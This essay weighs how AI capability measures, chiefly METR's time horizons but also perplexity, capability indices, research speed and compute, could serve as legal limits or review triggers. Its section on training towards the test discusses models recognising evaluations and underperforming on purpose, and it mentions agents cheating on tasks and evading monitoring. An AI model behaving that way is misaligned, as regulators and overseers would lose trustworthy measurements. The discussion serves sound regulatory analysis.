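As Mascellino reports its terms, the accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September sets no capability level. It asks companies to monitor what their models can do and to have an independent auditor, but the auditor checks whether the company's controls work. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord allows that its measures may eventually become law, so a numerical limit could still be introduced that way. On the same day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence"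 in place of "artificial intelligence". A US statute that prohibited superintelligence without defining it would now be badly ambiguous, and a numerical definition would at least make clear that the ban didn't cover every chatbot.

### A model rule

The shortest version of a time-horizon limit would be "No system may exceed a 50% time horizon of H hours on suite S." A legislature that had settled H and the success rate would still have to define nearly every other term.

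The statute would have to specify a task suite. If it named TH2, the regulator would have to keep using TH2 even after models had saturated it. If it named "METR's current suite", METR, a private nonprofit, could change which products are legal by adding tasks. A legislature would more likely let an agency adopt new versions, provided it first ran the old and new suites on the same models and adjusted H to match. That adjustment would be rough. When METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1, some models' horizons fell by more than half and others rose by more than half, so no single conversion factor would have worked.

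"System" is harder to define. METR tests a model inside one particular agent program, and better software around the same model can lengthen its horizon. The tester's computing budget also affects the result. People keep improving agent software after a model's release, so a model that was legal at release could exceed the limit a year later without further training.

Teams of agents make it harder to define the "system" that the law limits. If "system" means a single agent, a company could lawfully run a thousand agents that together finish projects no single one could. If it means any possible team, a developer can't know whether its model is legal, because a customer might later combine copies of it more effectively. A workable compromise would be to test each model in the strongest arrangement known on the day of the test, and to make anyone who builds a much stronger arrangement responsible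 for having the model retested in it.

"Exceed" could refer to the best estimate or to either end of the confidence interval, and that choice decides who bears the burden of proof. The word also doesn't specify when the limit applies. A developer may use a model for its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it. A rule that applied only to products on sale would not cover this internal use, which is what matters to anyone worried about AI speeding up AI research.

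### How METR tests a model

The rule also doesn't specify who runs the test. METR's procedure is the only working example of how to measure a time horizon, and METR describes it in some detail.

METR's staff first get access to the model and learn how it behaves. If the model isn't public, they set up access controls and work out any unfamiliar parts of its interface. If it is an open model that anyone can run, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because METR needs to keep some of its tasks private. They then try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose the agent software that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to its ability.

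The measurement uses a separate, larger set of tasks. METR starts six independent runs of each task, with limits on time and on the amount of text the agent may process. These roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. METR then checks for cheating, where an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag more by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes any scores. Staff also check that the agent had a large enough budget. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

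Several of these steps require people to use judgement, when they choose the software, decide which failures are spurious, and decide what counts as cheating. This is normal in research, but when a model is near a legal limit, a few such decisions could determine whether it exceeds the limit. Just five tasks accounted for nearly all of a five-hour difference in Opus 4.6's estimated horizon. A regulator would have to write the rules for these decisions before seeing any results, and would probably need a second team to review disputed runs without knowing which company's model produced them.

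METR also doesn't test every model, because it has limited capacity. It gives priority to tests that feed into assessments of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. Some estimates come late. For example, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR added it to its results eleven weeks later, on 3 February 2026. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest horizon grows by about 60% in that time.

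A government could fix this with money. If a regulator tested one model a month from each of five companies, at two weeks per test, the 60 tests a year would take 120 weeks of work, which three teams could do in parallel. METR could train these teams, since it already works with the AI Security Institute in Britain and assists the European AI Office. METR itself would be a poor permanent tester on its present terms, because it relies on the companies it tests for access to their models and free use of them. A body that can outlaw a product should be able to demand access to it and shouldn't depend on the company's goodwill for anything.

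### The score comes after the training

Testers need a working agent to measure a time horizon, so a regulator enforcing a ban on building systems with horizons above H hours would discover a breach only after the company had built one.

This matters more when a new model is much stronger than the one before. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year of normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview. If horizons normally double every 3.6 months, half a year's progress multiplies them by about 3.2, which would take a company from a third of the limit to just past it in one release.

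Tests during training would help, but running METR's full procedure on every intermediate version would be slow. The regulator doesn't need to know the horizon of a model that is clearly below the limit, so it could use a screening test of, say, 30 varied tasks that each take people H hours. A model exactly at the limit would pass about 15 of them and would have only about a 2% chance of passing 9 or fewer. A developer could continue training if its model passed 9 or fewer, but would otherwise have to stop for the full test. For a limit of several hundred hours, somebody would have to build and time those 30 tasks years in advance.

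Perplexity, which Kaplan considers useful for forecasting a model's strength, could also give early warning. A law could require the developer to file a forecast of the finished model's horizon and forbid the next stage of training if the forecast came too close to H. Nobody has published a record of how accurate such forecasts are, so the margin below H would have to be wide at first.

The law would need to say what happens to a model that exceeds the limit. The company could delete it, or the regulator could have it stored where nobody can run it. If every company with a test result over the limit were penalized, a company that suspected a high result would prefer not to test. It would be better to punish skipped or late tests severely and to be lenient with companies that report a high result promptly and stop immediately.

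### What companies let outsiders see

METR works inside AI companies by agreement, and its assessment of Anthropic shows how much access a company can grant voluntarily. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

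In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its own conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help its rivals. But outsiders still can't check the conclusion, and a ban based on such evidence would invite a court challenge. Courts can protect trade secrets by, for example, letting only the judge and a few cleared experts see them.

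Time horizons suit outside testing better than most of the alternatives, because a tester can measure one by running the model on the tester's own tasks, and can publish the result without revealing how the company trained the model. But the tester needs to know that it has the company's strongest model. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress hadn't sped up apart from a single jump, and that this argument fails once unreleased models are included. A regulator would therefore need the power to see a list of every large model a company has trained, and to inspect the company's computers to check the list.

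Outside testers also matter because companies and reviewers read the same evidence differently. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its models, which METR thought had little value as evidence because of its sample size, its wording and people's poor record at answering such questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

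Something similar happened with the newer threshold based on doubled progress. Anthropic told investors before its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, concluded from the policy and the public report that Anthropic had already met it. Even when a company acts in good faith, it has an interest in interpreting its own threshold narrowly, and that interest would be far stronger under a legal ceiling.

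### Training towards the test, or away from it

Training a model on tasks much like METR's may raise its measured time horizon more than its ability at other work. A developer whose model is near the legal limit, however, would benefit if the model did worse on the tested tasks but stayed just as useful to customers.

The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of when they are being evaluated or trained, and expects the main methods of auditing their alignment to decline further. A low score from a model that recognised the test would be weak evidence that it was under the limit. A high score would still be good evidence that it was over, provided the reviewers had ruled out cheating and the tasks hadn't leaked.

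A regulator can guard against deliberate underperformance by keeping most tasks secret, replacing some of them each year, and comparing the horizon with the model's results on other tests. A surprisingly short horizon in a model that ranked near the top on many benchmarks would be a reason to look at its training. The regulator could also test the version that customers use, since a company would lose money by making that one incompetent.

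However, keeping the tasks secret conflicts with fairness. A company facing a ban would reasonably ask to see the tasks and human times behind it, but the regulator could then no longer trust those tasks to test the company's next model. The regulator could show disputed tasks only to independent experts whom both sides accept, or release them after the case and build replacements. Replacing even twenty tasks that each take people a month would be slow and expensive, so a few lawsuits could use up a good part of the suite.

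### Perplexity

Pachocki's proposal is more flexible than a permanent cap. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of what models write while they reason. He expects new transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

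Lawmakers would have to agree on a unit before writing such a figure into law. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides it into 1,200 pieces and the other into 1,500, their losses per piece are 0.75 and 0.60, and a law prohibiting losses below 0.70 would ban only the second. Measuring loss per character of a shared text would remove this distortion.

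Kaplan also objects, according to oaoage, that a developer can shift its loss by changing the training mix or the test format. The larger problem is still that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, and more of his figures support this. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5.

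OpenAI's own graph supports the same point over a longer period. Mowshowitz reads it as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, though a change in how the models divide text may distort the comparison. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the 50% time horizon on TH1.1 rose from 3.5 minutes to more than 3.5 hours. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have permitted nearly all of that growth.

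A cap would still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If leading closed models behave the same way, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure they do, especially since a cap would lead companies to put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

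Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good but worse than other ways of pacing AI, and they want a third party to judge compliance. They also warn that while a cap holds, researchers will keep finding better training methods that nobody is allowed to use at full scale. If the government relaxes the cap or a company breaks it, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. Others could also steal the unused methods. A perplexity cap builds up somewhat less of this unused progress than a cap on general capability, because companies can still improve their models after pretraining. A time-horizon ceiling would limit improvements both during and after pretraining, so it would hold AI back more firmly but lead to a larger jump if it were relaxed or broken. Larsen and colleagues don't consider this objection decisive, since delay has value and a limit can be lifted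 gradually.

### Capability indices, research speed and computing power

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks do and depends less on any single test. Lifland and colleagues suggest that regulators use it, with some private benchmarks included to make it harder to game.

Both measures show AI progress speeding up in 2024, but they differ on when and by how much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. These results are close enough for forecasting, but laws based on the two measures could have triggered warnings six months apart.

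A limit on an index may also affect companies differently. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found Anthropic's scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when it included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the second explanation is right, a company that tunes its models to the tests would reach the limit sooner than an equally capable rival that doesn't.

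Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research gets closest to the danger many people have in mind, but a modest-looking number can be misleading. Cotra works through what a doubling of progress implies. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra then allows for new ideas getting harder to find, and guesses that AI now in effect makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast. Staff there informally report about twelve times.

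As a legal threshold, research speed has two weaknesses that time horizons lack. It describes a company over many months, so it can't show whether a particular model is legal. Changes in it also take a long time to detect, and METR needed about a year of new models to see this one. Like time horizons, research speed has wide intervals. METR's interval for the 1.9-fold figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's threshold of 2 is near the middle of both ranges.

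Computing power is the easiest to measure, and a regulator can check it before training starts. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) calls limits on computing power easy to agree on but fairly easy to game. Epoch AI notes that better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed limit permits a stronger model every year. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

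| Measure | When it becomes available | Can outsiders compare companies? | Main weakness as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | once a model works as an agent | yes, if one body tests them all | few tasks long enough to measure high limits |
| Perplexity | during pretraining | only with a shared text and unit | misses what models learn after pretraining |
| Capability index | after training | mostly | points have no meaning outside the index |
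| Research speed | after many months | hardly, since the evidence is private | describes a company, not a system |
| Computing power | before training | yes, from records and inspections | permits stronger models every year |

Lifland and colleagues also suggest a rule that needs no capability score. Companies could use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model that old would have a time horizon between a fifth and a sixth as long as the newest model's. If they double every seven months, it would be about two fifths as long. A regulator could use training records to check when a model finished training, but it would also have to determine which work counts as AI research. The rule would slow progress without stopping it, so it couldn't replace a ceiling.

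### Ceiling, trigger or indicator

A law could use a time horizon in three ways, which require very different levels of accuracy. A ceiling, where the number alone decides whether a system is legal, requires the most. Companies know which systems are allowed, and officials have little room to give way under pressure. But the law inherits every weakness in the measurement, and the regulator may have to ban a system that everyone agrees is harmless or permit one that everyone fears.

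If a law used the time horizon as a trigger, a company whose model reached the limit would have to stop and submit to a review. Company safety policies and the EU's computing threshold already work similarly. The reviewers could test for specific dangers, check the company's security, and decide whether and how the company may continue. Leicht calls such requirements safety gates.

A crude measurement can be good enough to trigger a review because the regulator can set the threshold low. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate. With that uncertainty, a regulator who wanted to be fairly sure of catching every model at the limit would have to act when the measured horizon reached 18% of the limit. If a model's measurement happened to be right, that would be almost nine months early on the current trend. Banning a useful product nine months too early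 would be a serious loss, whereas reviewing it early would add some weeks of work and delay. The regulator could then repeat the review for each stronger model.

The weakness of using a time horizon as a trigger is that it leaves the real decision to reviewers and gives them no standard for making it. They might approve every model, particularly if they had to weigh a vague risk against a product worth billions. Lifland and colleagues would have outside assessors estimate the risk directly, with a rule such as less than 1% existential risk per month. They consider this the best system in principle, but concede that its subjectivity makes it vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% monthly risk from a 0.2% one, so the assessors' general outlook would probably decide many cases.

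The least demanding way for a law to use a time horizon is as one indicator among several. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki suggests this approach. oaoage lists the measures Anthropic has in mind as general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A time horizon could serve as evidence of the first, and partly of the third. The regulator would consider all the measures together, so a company would find it harder to escape the limit by manipulating a single score. A protein-design model with no software ability could still come to the regulator's attention through other tests.

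A law that only required officials to consider several indicators would be easy to ignore. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether models crossed Anthropic's own threshold, and a vaguer standard would produce more such disputes, each of which might last as long as a generation of models. The legislature could limit officials' discretion by specifying what happens when a model exceeds set levels on a combination of measures. For example, if a model exceeded the level on any two of three measures, training would stop automatically, and the company would have to persuade the regulator that it was safe to resume.
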